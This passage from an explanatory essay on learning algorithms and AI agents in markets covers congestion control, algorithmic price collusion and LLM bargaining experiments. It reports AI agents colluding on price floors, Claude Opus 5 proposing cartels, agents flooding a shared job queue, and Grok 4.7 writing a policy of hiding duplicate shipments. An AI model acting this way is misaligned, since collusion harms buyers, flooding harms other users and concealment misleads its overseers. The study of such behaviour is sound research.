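Mishra and colleagues asked whether every sender would switch from CUBIC to BBR. BBR's limit on data in transit does not depend on how many CUBIC flows share the link (a flow is one sender's stream of data). The BBR flows on a link therefore tend to get a certain share of it together, and each gets less as more join. The table applies the model's equations to ten flows on a 100-megabit-per-second link, with a buffer that holds three times the data needed to fill the link. It assumes that all the CUBIC flows cut back at the same moment.

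| BBR flows out of ten | Each BBR flow | Each CUBIC flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 25 |

The first sender to switch from CUBIC to BBR gains a lot. But with five senders using each, one that switched in either direction would drop from 10 to 8.3, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium. If the CUBIC flows cut back one at a time rather than all at once, the BBR flows together get about 64% of the link's capacity, and the equilibrium shifts to six BBR flows.

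Tests on real equipment broadly supported the model. With one flow of each kind, its predictions were within 5% over a wide range of buffer sizes. With 50 flows, Mishra and colleagues compared every possible mixture to see whether any sender would gain by switching. The stable mixtures they found were in the predicted range, except with very deep buffers. Deeper buffers favored CUBIC.

Unlike the fishery, the link has the same capacity however hard the senders push, so one sender's extra throughput comes directly out of the others' share. The loss they all share is delay. In a ten-flow test, the queue stayed about equally long at every mixture until all ten flows used BBR, and only then became short, as BBR's designers wanted. Each sender that switches to BBR can gain throughput for itself, but the equilibrium is reached well before all of them have switched.

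### How far the prediction holds

The model covers long transfers by senders with equal round-trip times. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, pointed out in a discussion thread about the paper (Taht, 2022) that it does not cover short flows such as web pages. When Mishra and colleagues ran 30 flows with three different round-trip times, they still found stable mixtures, in which the senders with the shortest round trips kept CUBIC. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) give a different forecast for part of the network in the title of their experimental study, *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*.

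Averages can also conceal large swings. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) shows that the two algorithms often take turns at dominating the link. A BBR sender keeps an estimate of the round-trip time on an empty link. If the estimate goes 10 seconds without an update, the sender almost stops sending for a fifth of a second to measure it again. If CUBIC still has packets in the queue then, the estimate comes out too high, by 34% in one example. BBR then keeps more data in transit, which reduces CUBIC's share. By the next measurement CUBIC's queue is small, so the estimate is accurate, BBR reduces the data it has in transit, and CUBIC's share grows again. In tests with ten flows, these swings occurred when one to five of the flows used BBR, which was also when BBR's excess share was largest. A measurement lasting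 only a few seconds could show either algorithm with the larger share.

The version of BBR matters too. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured three versions against a single CUBIC flow.

| Version | Shallow buffer | Deep buffer |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | More than its fair share | Less |
| BBRv2 | Less | Less |
| BBRv3 | About its fair share | Less |

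Google revised BBR partly because the first version was unfair to older senders, so it deliberately removed some of the newcomer's advantage. The two earlier models that Sarpkaya and colleagues tested do not describe BBRv3 well, and Mishra and colleagues built their model for the first version. The general argument for a mixture depends only on a few newcomers getting more than their fair share, but BBRv3 may not get more than its fair share against a single CUBIC flow.

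### Learned congestion control beside CUBIC

PCC Vivace, a 2018 algorithm, is closer to a learner. It tries slightly different sending rates, scores the results, and moves toward the rate that scored better, so it adapts by a fixed rule, as Cedar's repricer does. Mishra and colleagues ran it alongside CUBIC on a 100-megabit link with ten flows. When only a few flows used Vivace, they took far more than their fair share, as BBR did, so the same reasoning predicts a stable mixture. Copa, an algorithm designed to keep delays low, got less than its fair share in every mixture.

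The PCC Vivace result comes from one test of an older algorithm with one buffer size. It does not show whether a sender trained by modern deep reinforcement learning would take more bandwidth, or whether it would learn to exploit the fact that CUBIC slows down after every loss.

### Learning firms in a simulated economy

A learner can raise the total in a whole economy, because there is no fixed capacity to divide. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*. Their economy had 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods. By default, the consumer-goods firms followed a rule of thumb. A firm that sold out at a below-average price raised its price, and one that sold out at an above-average price made more. A firm with unsold goods cut its price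 or made less.

The researchers replaced between one and 20 of these 100 firms with Q-learners rewarded for profit and penalized for going bankrupt. After training, the learners consistently earned more than the rule-of-thumb firms. Their strategy depended on how many shops each consumer compared. When consumers visited only two, a lone learner made few goods and charged very high prices. When consumers visited five, it priced just below its rivals and sold far more, which the paper calls "dumping".

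When three or more learners shared one policy, undercutting no longer increased their earnings. They charged about the market price, produced moderate amounts, and earned much less than one or two learners had. Learners with separate policies did better. Three of them could still all undercut the market, and larger groups split into smaller ones with different strategies.

Total output rose in every case. Stability, however, depended on the learners' strategy. Brusatin and colleagues measured it by how much output varied over the last 1,000 steps. One or two undercutting learners made the economy less stable than it was with none, because they pushed rule-of-thumb firms toward bankruptcy. Once three or more learners shared a policy and charged the market price, the economy became more stable than it was with no learners. When learners had separate policies, some kept undercutting, and the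 economy was less stable than with a shared policy.

This result is more hopeful than the fishery's, but it depends on rivals that never improve their rule, however often it bankrupts them. Real firms would probably drop the rule or copy the learners. The simulation does show why measuring average output is not enough. An economy can produce more on average while its weaker firms fail more often, and workers and lenders would bear some of the losses.

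### A queue that agents flooded

A recent experiment with language-model agents resembles the fishery's worst row, in which everybody optimizes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described agents that managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

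We cannot calculate how much work was lost from those two numbers, because the loss depends on how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had asked less often. Measuring it requires a second run with a limit on requests. The number of requests is also less surprising than it looks, because a single program polling at that speed makes 108,000 an hour.

To see why an agent would do this, suppose ten agents share a queue that gives each free slot to whoever asks next. If nine of them ask once a minute and one asks 30 times a second, the fast one makes 1,800 of every 1,809 requests and gets about 99.5% of the slots. Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each gets a tenth of the slots, just as when they all asked once a minute, but the system has to handle 1,800 times as many requests. If handling them uses bandwidth that the jobs need, every agent ends up with less than at the start.

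Anthropic attributes the flood partly to similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the stage in which one agent gains at the others' expense may be very short or never occur. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. More simply, the queue's operator could ignore all but one request a minute from each agent, so that an agent would gain nothing by asking more often.

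## Allowing for rivals that retune, copy or coordinate

A shop that keeps losing customers to a learner will eventually respond. It can retune its old software, buy the learner's system, close, or end up charging high prices alongside the learner. These responses affect the learner's profit very differently, and some leave buyers worse off.

### What each response does to the learner's profit

Several of the pricing experiments described earlier used a market with an equilibrium price of 1.47 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of 1.92. Each unit costs 1, and seller $i$ sells

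$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{4(2-p_j)}},$$

where the sum covers all the sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.92 until one of them starts to learn.

| What the rival does | Learner's price | Rival's price | Learner's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before anyone learns) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Keeps its old price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
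| Retunes once | 1.66 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| Buys the same system, and both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Settles into high prices with the learner | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Closes | 1.80 | – | 0.552 | – |

The rival can reverse the learner's lead by retuning once, to a well-chosen price that a person could find with a spreadsheet. If the learner then cuts its own price and the two keep best-responding to each other, both prices end up at 1.47. The learner gains 0.075 a period while its rival does not adapt, but once both compete, it earns 0.114 a period less than at the start. Each period of advantage therefore offsets only about two-thirds of the loss from a later period of competition.

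The learner does best if the rival closes. But the rival still earns 0.201 a period before rent and wages, and could earn more by retuning, so a shop whose owner watches its prices should seldom close for this reason alone. If it does close, the learner's high profits may attract a new shop.

If rivals buy the same system, the result could be either competition at a price of 1.47 or high prices of 1.92. The learner loses its lead either way, but it earns 50% more at the higher price, at customers' expense.

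### A newcomer and an incumbent that changes its price

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) used the same market to test what happens to a learner when its rival changes. The incumbent was a Q-learning program that had finished training and followed a fixed policy. The newcomer used DQN and based each decision on recent prices.

The newcomer first observed the settled market and stored 4,000 observations. During training, it kept its latest 400 experiences in a separate store and learned from a mixture of the two. Whenever its average recent profit fell below a threshold, it drew more heavily on the recent store. This let it start from its earlier observations without relying too heavily on old data after the market changed.

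The newcomer quickly learned to exploit the incumbent's unchanged policy. Grondin and colleagues then temporarily lowered the incumbent's price to just above the equilibrium price. The newcomer cut its price immediately, kept adjusting until it settled at a new level, and adjusted again when the incumbent returned to its old policy. They report that this flexibility raised the newcomer's profits in both the short and the long run.

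Adjusting its price cannot preserve the newcomer's lead, though. If the incumbent charges 1.80, the newcomer does best at 1.61 and earns 0.364. If the incumbent then drops to 1.48, the demand formula gives the newcomer 0.211 if it stays at 1.61 and 0.226 if it moves to its new best price. Moving therefore recovers only about a tenth of the loss, because the rest of the lost profit had depended on the incumbent's high price.

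The researchers imposed both of the incumbent's changes, so the experiment does not show how soon a real competitor would react to its losses. The outcome also depended heavily on the newcomer's reward. In another version, where that reward also counted the incumbent's market share, the newcomer quickly brought the market to collusive prices instead of exploiting the incumbent.

### How German petrol stations responded

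German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Since August 2013, they have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software that its vendors described as artificial intelligence became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

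No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft of their paper, inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behavior. They looked at three measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if two of those breaks fell within four weeks of each other, and about 30% of stations qualified.

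Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarized the version accepted for publication in an article with the same main title. That version stopped using the size of price changes and added responses to crude oil prices and local weather. About 20% of stations then qualified. Most of the breaks still came in mid-2017, as expected if the method was detecting the new software.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example in how well they are managed. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidize new software for reasons unrelated to competition on a particular street. Clark and Ershov report that, by this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

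The average conceals the most important result here, which is that the effect depended on whether every station in a market adopted. In the 2021 draft, the average margin in a two-station market did not change when one station adopted, but rose by 3.2 euro cents a liter, or about 38%, when both did. The published paper finds the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), announcing a webinar by Ershov, gives 30%.

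A lone adopter may still have gained. The researchers averaged margins over the whole market, so the adopter's margin could have risen while its rival's fell. Margins also leave out sales volume, and a station that undercuts its neighbor may earn more by selling more fuel. The finding is stronger evidence about buyers, who paid more once every station had the software but not, on average, when only one did.

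Grondin and colleagues object that such field studies cannot distinguish collusive strategies from better pricing models that arrive at the same time. But better forecasts of costs and demand should also help a station with no local competitors. In the draft, there was no statistically significant change in those stations' margins, and in the published version the effect on them was much weaker.

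The timing also suggests that the programs learned something about each other. Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Some increase in speed was inevitable because fast reactions were one of the signs used to identify adopters, but that does not explain why the stations sped up only for cuts. The researchers had no access to the software and could not tell whether neighboring stations used the same product. They also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any firm involved.

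### Two Q-learners that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) made economists take this possibility seriously. It simulated two identical Q-learning programs competing in the market described above. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the equilibrium price to just above the joint-profit-maximizing one, and each stored both prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries to fill in. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

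Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is a seller's average profit after training, $\pi_N$ its profit in equilibrium and $\pi_M$ its profit when both charge the joint-profit-maximizing price. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and experimentation settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

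High prices alone would have been weak evidence of collusion, because programs can also overprice by mistake. Economists usually use "collusion" to mean high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for one period, then let both continue.

The other program retaliated. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, it cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

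Two further tests support this reading. Programs with no memory cannot respond to a past price cut, and their profit gains were barely higher than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. Retaliation does little to deter programs that put little weight on the future, and the gain fell to 16% when the weight on the next period was 0.35. The gain also fell as sellers were added, from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

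Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each trained program could have gained by switching to a best response, and found an average of only 0.2%. They concluded that a smarter opponent would find very little to exploit in a trained pair. The newcomer's success against a trained Q-learner in the study by Grondin and colleagues seems at odds with this conclusion. That incumbent may have learned weaker punishments. Calculating the best response to its final policy would show whether it had.

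### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that training takes far too long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Training also reduces earnings. In a simple repeated game, Grondin and colleagues found that an agent that stopped experimenting early and never settled on full cooperation earned about 17% more over a million rounds than one that eventually cooperated but took longer to learn.

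Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise long before training ends, and that a firm can train its program in a simulator. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained programs with new partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what each program had learned worked only with its old partner. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time, but a tenth of 850,000 hourly price changes would still take almost ten years.

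Prices can also settle above the competitive level when sellers use newer learning methods. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues found this in *By Fair Means or Foul*, which replaced the Q-learning tables with the deep-learning methods PPO and DQN in markets with three and five sellers. The result is evidence against the objection that only a very simple algorithm behaves this way. However, each run lasted 3.65 million price changes, so the objection that learning takes too long remains.

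Schlechtinger and colleagues also found high prices when sellers could not see what their rivals charged. These prices are harder to call collusion, because a seller that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot retaliate directly against it. When prices were visible, the average price was above the level that would have earned the sellers the most, and prices rose and fell in a repeating cycle. By Calvano and colleagues' standard, some of this looks more like a failure to find the best price than like collusion.

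Grondin and colleagues question the punishment for a different reason. When they forced one trained program to raise its price, the other cut its own, although a rival's price rise gives a seller nothing to punish. They suggest that the programs had learned to return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had already argued that the return was not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense as punishment but not as a simple return to the usual prices.

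The two findings may be compatible. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, almost any departure from the usual pair of prices was followed by low prices, which then rose again. Programs like these would also cut their prices after a rival raised its own. They may have no concept of punishment, but a seller still loses money by undercutting them.

The dispute over exploration settings is the most relevant to a lone learner. The original experiments gave both sellers the same settings. When Grondin and colleagues let one seller experiment for longer than the other, that seller earned more because it was still learning after its rival had settled. High profits for both sellers became difficult to reach. Two firms that install similar software at different times, or with different settings, may therefore end up with one still learning and the other no longer adapting. Calvano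 and colleagues listed differences between algorithms as an open question.

### What helps or hinders collusion between language models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) studied that question with language models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used the same market, but the sellers were mostly copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave each seller its costs and the weight to put on future profits, but not the demand formula. In each round, a seller saw up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and, in most versions, its rival's prices. It then set a price and wrote a plan for later rounds.

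The researchers ran each version ten times. A run ended once all the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers told "patient" sellers to weight the next round's profit at 0.95 and "short-sighted" sellers to weight it at zero.

| Sellers | Rounds until the run ended | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
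| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that had stopped learning | 1,000 | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1,000 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
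| Four patient | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1,000 | 1.51 | 3% |

Training time is much less of an obstacle here. The 195 rounds that two patient sellers needed include 100 in which prices held steady, so the sellers reached their final prices after about 95. A shop that changed its price every hour would reach its final price in about four days.

Differences between the sellers usually lowered prices, but lower prices did not mean higher profits for the seller with the advantage. Keppo and colleagues describe one typical run of each pairing in detail, and the demand formula gives the profits at those prices.

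| Pairing | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and patient | 1.80 and 1.80 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.65 and 1.60 | 0.26 and 0.30 |
| Without and with the rival's prices | 1.60 and 1.55 | 0.25 and 0.28 |
| Smaller and larger model | 1.80 and 1.75 | 0.30 and 0.34 |

The short-sighted seller beat its patient rival but earned less than it would have as one of two patient sellers. The better-informed seller had the same problem. It tried a higher price, but its rival did not follow, so it turned to undercutting. Bichler and colleagues also found that hiding the rival's price lowered prices, which gives this result some independent support.

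Of the models that had an edge over their rivals, only the larger model also did slightly better than in an equal pairing. Keppo and colleagues call it the leader and the smaller model the follower. Over the first 344 rounds of the run they describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times. In its written reasoning, the larger model repeatedly mentioned avoiding a price war, while the smaller one mentioned matching its rival.

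The prices are more ambiguous. The smaller model charged more on average during those rounds, 1.89 against 1.82. Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one undercut it slightly and stayed there. A seller profiting from a rival that held prices up would also behave this way. Either way, the difference in model size did not protect buyers, though it more than doubled the time the sellers took to settle.

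Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing language models with Q-learners prevents collusion, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about patience. A Q-learner that keeps jumping between prices will fail a test that requires prices to stay within 5% of each other, even if those prices are high. For runs that failed the test, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, which makes them look more competitive than an average would. Even so, the price was slightly higher in the market with a Q-learner that was still learning than in the market with two language models, one of which could not see its rival's prices.

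The percentages also misstate the effect of adding sellers, because they compare every market with the two-seller equilibrium, and equilibrium prices fall as sellers enter. The demand formula gives equilibrium prices of 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Actual prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels. Five sellers did not settle on a common price, but they were not fully competitive either. Three sellers averaged 2.00, the price that maximizes their joint profit, although they may have settled there because a round number is easy to agree on without talking.

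A second model, GPT-5-mini, gave more extreme results. Two patient copies charged 2.31, which is 57% above equilibrium. This was so far above the most profitable price that each earned only about 0.24, barely more than under competition. A patient copy paired with a short-sighted one charged 2.00, and at that price each would earn about 0.33. Making the sellers different lowered the price but brought their profits closer to those of a perfect cartel.

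Two short-sighted copies of GPT-5-mini charged 1.05, as did two patient copies instructed to avoid collusion. Either short-sighted seller could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about 1.33, so neither was maximizing even its immediate profit. The instruction changed what the patient copies did, but a firm would have little reason to keep a prompt that cost it nearly all its profit. These results come from five runs of each version.

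### Pricing with and without private messages

The sellers in those experiments could communicate only through their prices. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that compared agents with and without a private channel. Between three and eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. Agents with the channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

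When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but gives no price levels. Matching prices alone doesn't establish collusion, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when competition has driven it down to cost. The price floors that agents agreed on in the version with messages are much clearer evidence of collusion.

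Anthropic links the behavior to the similarity between agents, which it also blamed for the flooded job queue. That similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. A firm that buys the same system as a competitor will therefore behave more like that competitor, but that alone does not determine whether prices will be high or low.

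### When upgrades lower prices and when they raise them

Keppo and colleagues derive a condition for high prices to last between two sellers. Let $\pi_D$ be a seller's profit on the day it undercuts, $\pi_C$ its profit while both charge the high price, and $\pi_N$ its profit in equilibrium. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the rival detects an undercut, in which case both charge the equilibrium price from then on. Undercutting doesn't pay if the seller's weight on the next day's profit is at least

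$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{(\pi_D - \pi_C) + \rho\,(\pi_C - \pi_N)}.$$

Suppose Ash buys Dale's system and both now charge €30. If Ash always notices a price cut by Dale, the required weight is 0.4, the same as against Birch's price-matching rule. If Ash notices only one cut in ten, the required weight rises to about 0.87. Dale's temptation to cut depends on how well Ash can see Dale's prices, not on Dale's own data.

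A shop that cares about next year's profit values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it would easily meet either threshold, but its software may not. The software may maximize only today's profit, whatever the shop's owner would prefer, and two such programs should end up at €25. Both the Q-learning and the DeepSeek experiments support this. The planning horizon written into the software is therefore the best-supported of the predictors tested here.

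If both programs look ahead, the formula shows that €30 can last, but it doesn't show that they will reach it. Both charging €25 is also an equilibrium, so the programs have to find the higher price by experiment or by reasoning. They are more likely to find it if they can see each other's prices, respond quickly to a cut, and have few other competitors. The German stations met all three conditions in markets where every station had adopted. Brown and MacKay showed that a fast rule can also raise prices without any of this, so a slow response from one seller does not guarantee competition.

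Competition is more likely to return if the rival retunes its old software to respond only to current sales, or buys a system that cannot see Dale's prices or plan ahead. Using different types of algorithm may also help, but the evidence covers only one kind of pairing. Collusion weakens but does not end when sellers enter and leave the market. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller come and go at random, the average profit gain fell to just under 60%, and cutting prices became profitable in a sizable share of cases.

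Prices soon after an upgrade don't reliably show where they will settle. If Ash's new system spends its first months experimenting at low prices, a regulator could easily mistake that for lasting competition. The retrained Q-learners went through such a dip before their profits recovered, and in the German two-station markets, margins had still not risen six months after both stations adopted.

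## Comparing the predictions with markets run by AI agents

In the freight tournament, language models lost to the better conventional negotiating programs. In the two-firm pricing market, a language model undercut bandit algorithms that were still experimenting. In other experiments, language models acted for every participant. These experiments are a rough check on the predictions, since their agents bargain, exchange messages and sometimes trade real goods.

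### Stronger models and learning agents

These experiments vary how capable each agent's model is. They do not compare an agent that learns with agents that don't.

Like the language model in the two-firm pricing market, a deployed model usually keeps the same weights and adapts only within its context, the text it reads before each decision, including its own notes. In the experiments behind Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.7 ran a simulated vending-machine business and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which would be lost if the notes were deleted.

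Larger changes come when the developer replaces the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games in which it competed with other shops. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. A shop that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have changed its conduct without learning anything from its own market.

Still, giving one participant a stronger model while the others keep theirs measures how much that participant gains by deviating alone. It doesn't show whether a learning agent would have found that deviation.

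### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

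Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In the one real market, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
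|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. The median price was $12, so $2.50 was substantial. Each deal has two parties, so the average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals. At that rate, the better model would be worth about $14 per person through better prices, on a budget of $100.

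A better price for one side is a worse price for the other. The two estimates nearly cancel, so if the seller and the buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price of an item rises by only 23 cents. When only one person upgrades, the loss therefore falls mainly on a trading partner. Ash, by contrast, was a competitor of Dale's. The two extra deals may have come from competitors, because an Opus seller that closes a sale first leaves one fewer buyer for the other sellers. Comparing the total number of deals in the mixed and all-Opus markets would help show whether stronger agents created new trades or only took them from competitors.

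Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. These buyers did not buy the same goods, and the estimated price effect for a given item is less than half of that $5.55 gap. Even this estimate may be slightly too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so part of the effect may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

The people with the weaker model seemed not to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, Haiku's deals were rated 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This ranking is weaker evidence than the fairness scores, because with so few people, a split of at least 20 to 8 was needed for statistical significance.

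### Project Swap

Nine months later, Anthropic ran a more controlled version with books, described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their tastes for roughly five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could judge the agents' choices against their rankings.

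The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. This repetition removes much of the luck that affects a single run. The model again affected the negotiating outcome more than the instructions did.

This time, agents told to be ruthless had a slight edge, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. These concessions may explain part of the ruthless agents' edge. If so, the edge would shrink in a market where every agent was ruthless, much as Dale's gain shrinks once Ash stops keeping its price high.

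Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, which limited people's results more than bargaining skill did. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But with rankings this inaccurate, even a stronger model will sometimes bargain well for the wrong book. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one that person already had.

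### Buyers and sellers of unequal strength

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over cars, electronics and real estate for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model in the set. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much.

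OpenAI's o3 got the best prices but did not earn the most. It won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded least as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-3.5 closed many deals on thin margins. Some of those deals should not have happened, because one of the five budgets was 20% below the wholesale cost, and any sale at that budget had to be either above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost.

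The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model shifted the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A later experiment suggests that the seller's knowledge of the wholesale cost does not explain this difference.

In that experiment, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave the private information to the buyer. A seller produces goods at 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them at 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand $D$ is 80 units or 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity $q$ and a total payment $T$, with profits of

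$$\pi_{\text{buyer}} = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D, q)] - T, \qquad \pi_{\text{seller}} = T - 30q.$$

When average demand is 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the best order is 80 units. If demand follows a bell curve, the buyer expects to sell about 76 of them, for a joint profit of about 2,160. A payment of 3,480 would split that profit equally.

With GPT-5.2 selling, a buyer using GPT-5.2 received 37.9% of the joint profit and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini received 35.2%, a difference of about 58 on a joint profit of 2,160. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share was about 52%, roughly 17 percentage points higher than when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini. Downgrading the seller therefore reduced its owner's share by around 14 points, while downgrading the buyer reduced its owner's share by about 3. The asymmetry is close to the one that Zhu and colleagues found, although here the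 other side had the private information.

Across model families, the stronger model did not reliably get the larger share. Liang and Xu first had each model bargain with a copy of itself. Buyers received 40% of the joint profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the three companies' best models bargained with one another, Qwen kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Part of that difference may come from their opponents, because Qwen had to sell to Gemini, which averaged a 67% share as a buyer, while Gemini did not sell to itself in these matches.

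The three models were also similar in capability. By the study's measure, their negotiations achieved between 98.2% and 99.8% of the possible joint profit. The result shows that different companies' models have different bargaining habits, and that these habits can outweigh a small difference in capability. Pairing one company's best model with another's weakest would show whether the habits can also outweigh a large difference.

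### Why some instructions matter and others don't

Participants who told their Project Deal agents to bargain aggressively gained no measurable advantage. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also initially asked for about $26 more, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Liang and Xu, however, found that one line in the prompt explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in how agents divided the profit.

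That line stated each side's patience, $\delta$, the fraction of a profit's value that remains after one more round of bargaining. Theory predicts a large effect. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, where both sides know everything, the party that makes the first offer receives

$$\frac{1 - \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1 \delta_2}$$

of the joint profit, where $\delta_1$ is its own patience and $\delta_2$ the other side's. A buyer with a patience of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 would get 94%. If the two values were swapped, the buyer would get 16%.

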